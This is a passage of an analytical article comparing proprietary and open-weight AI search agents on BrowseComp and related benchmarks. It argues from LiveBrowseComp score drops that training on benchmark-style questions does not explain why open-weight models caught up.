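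BrowseComp can no longer show whether proprietary models have moved ahead again. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only 1.1 points on it, but scored 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, another test in OpenAI's table. Moonshot writes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, although K3 beat both on BrowseComp. Similar BrowseComp scores are therefore weak evidence of similar overall performance. HyperBrowseComp would leave more room for differences to appear, but its developers tested only models from Google and OpenAI.

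### Training for the test is common to both

Open-weight developers train their agents on thousands of artificial questions modelled on BrowseComp, which could raise their scores without making them equally good at other searches. But proprietary developers have done something similar. According to Steel.dev's earlier list, OpenAI acknowledged training its original DeepResearch for BrowseComp-style tasks.

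This kind of training doesn't appear to have inflated open-weight scores more than proprietary ones, because both groups lost a similar number of points on fresh questions in the *LiveBrowseComp* results. The four proprietary models scored an average of 30 points lower on the fresh questions than on BrowseComp, and the seven open-weight models scored 28 points lower. Compared with BrowseComp-ZH, the drops were 35 points for the proprietary models and 37 for the open-weight models.

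These averages make it unlikely that training for the benchmarks explains why open-weight models caught up, at least up to April 2026. K3, the open-weight model with the highest BrowseComp score, came out later and can't be checked the same way yet because it has no published LiveBrowseComp score.
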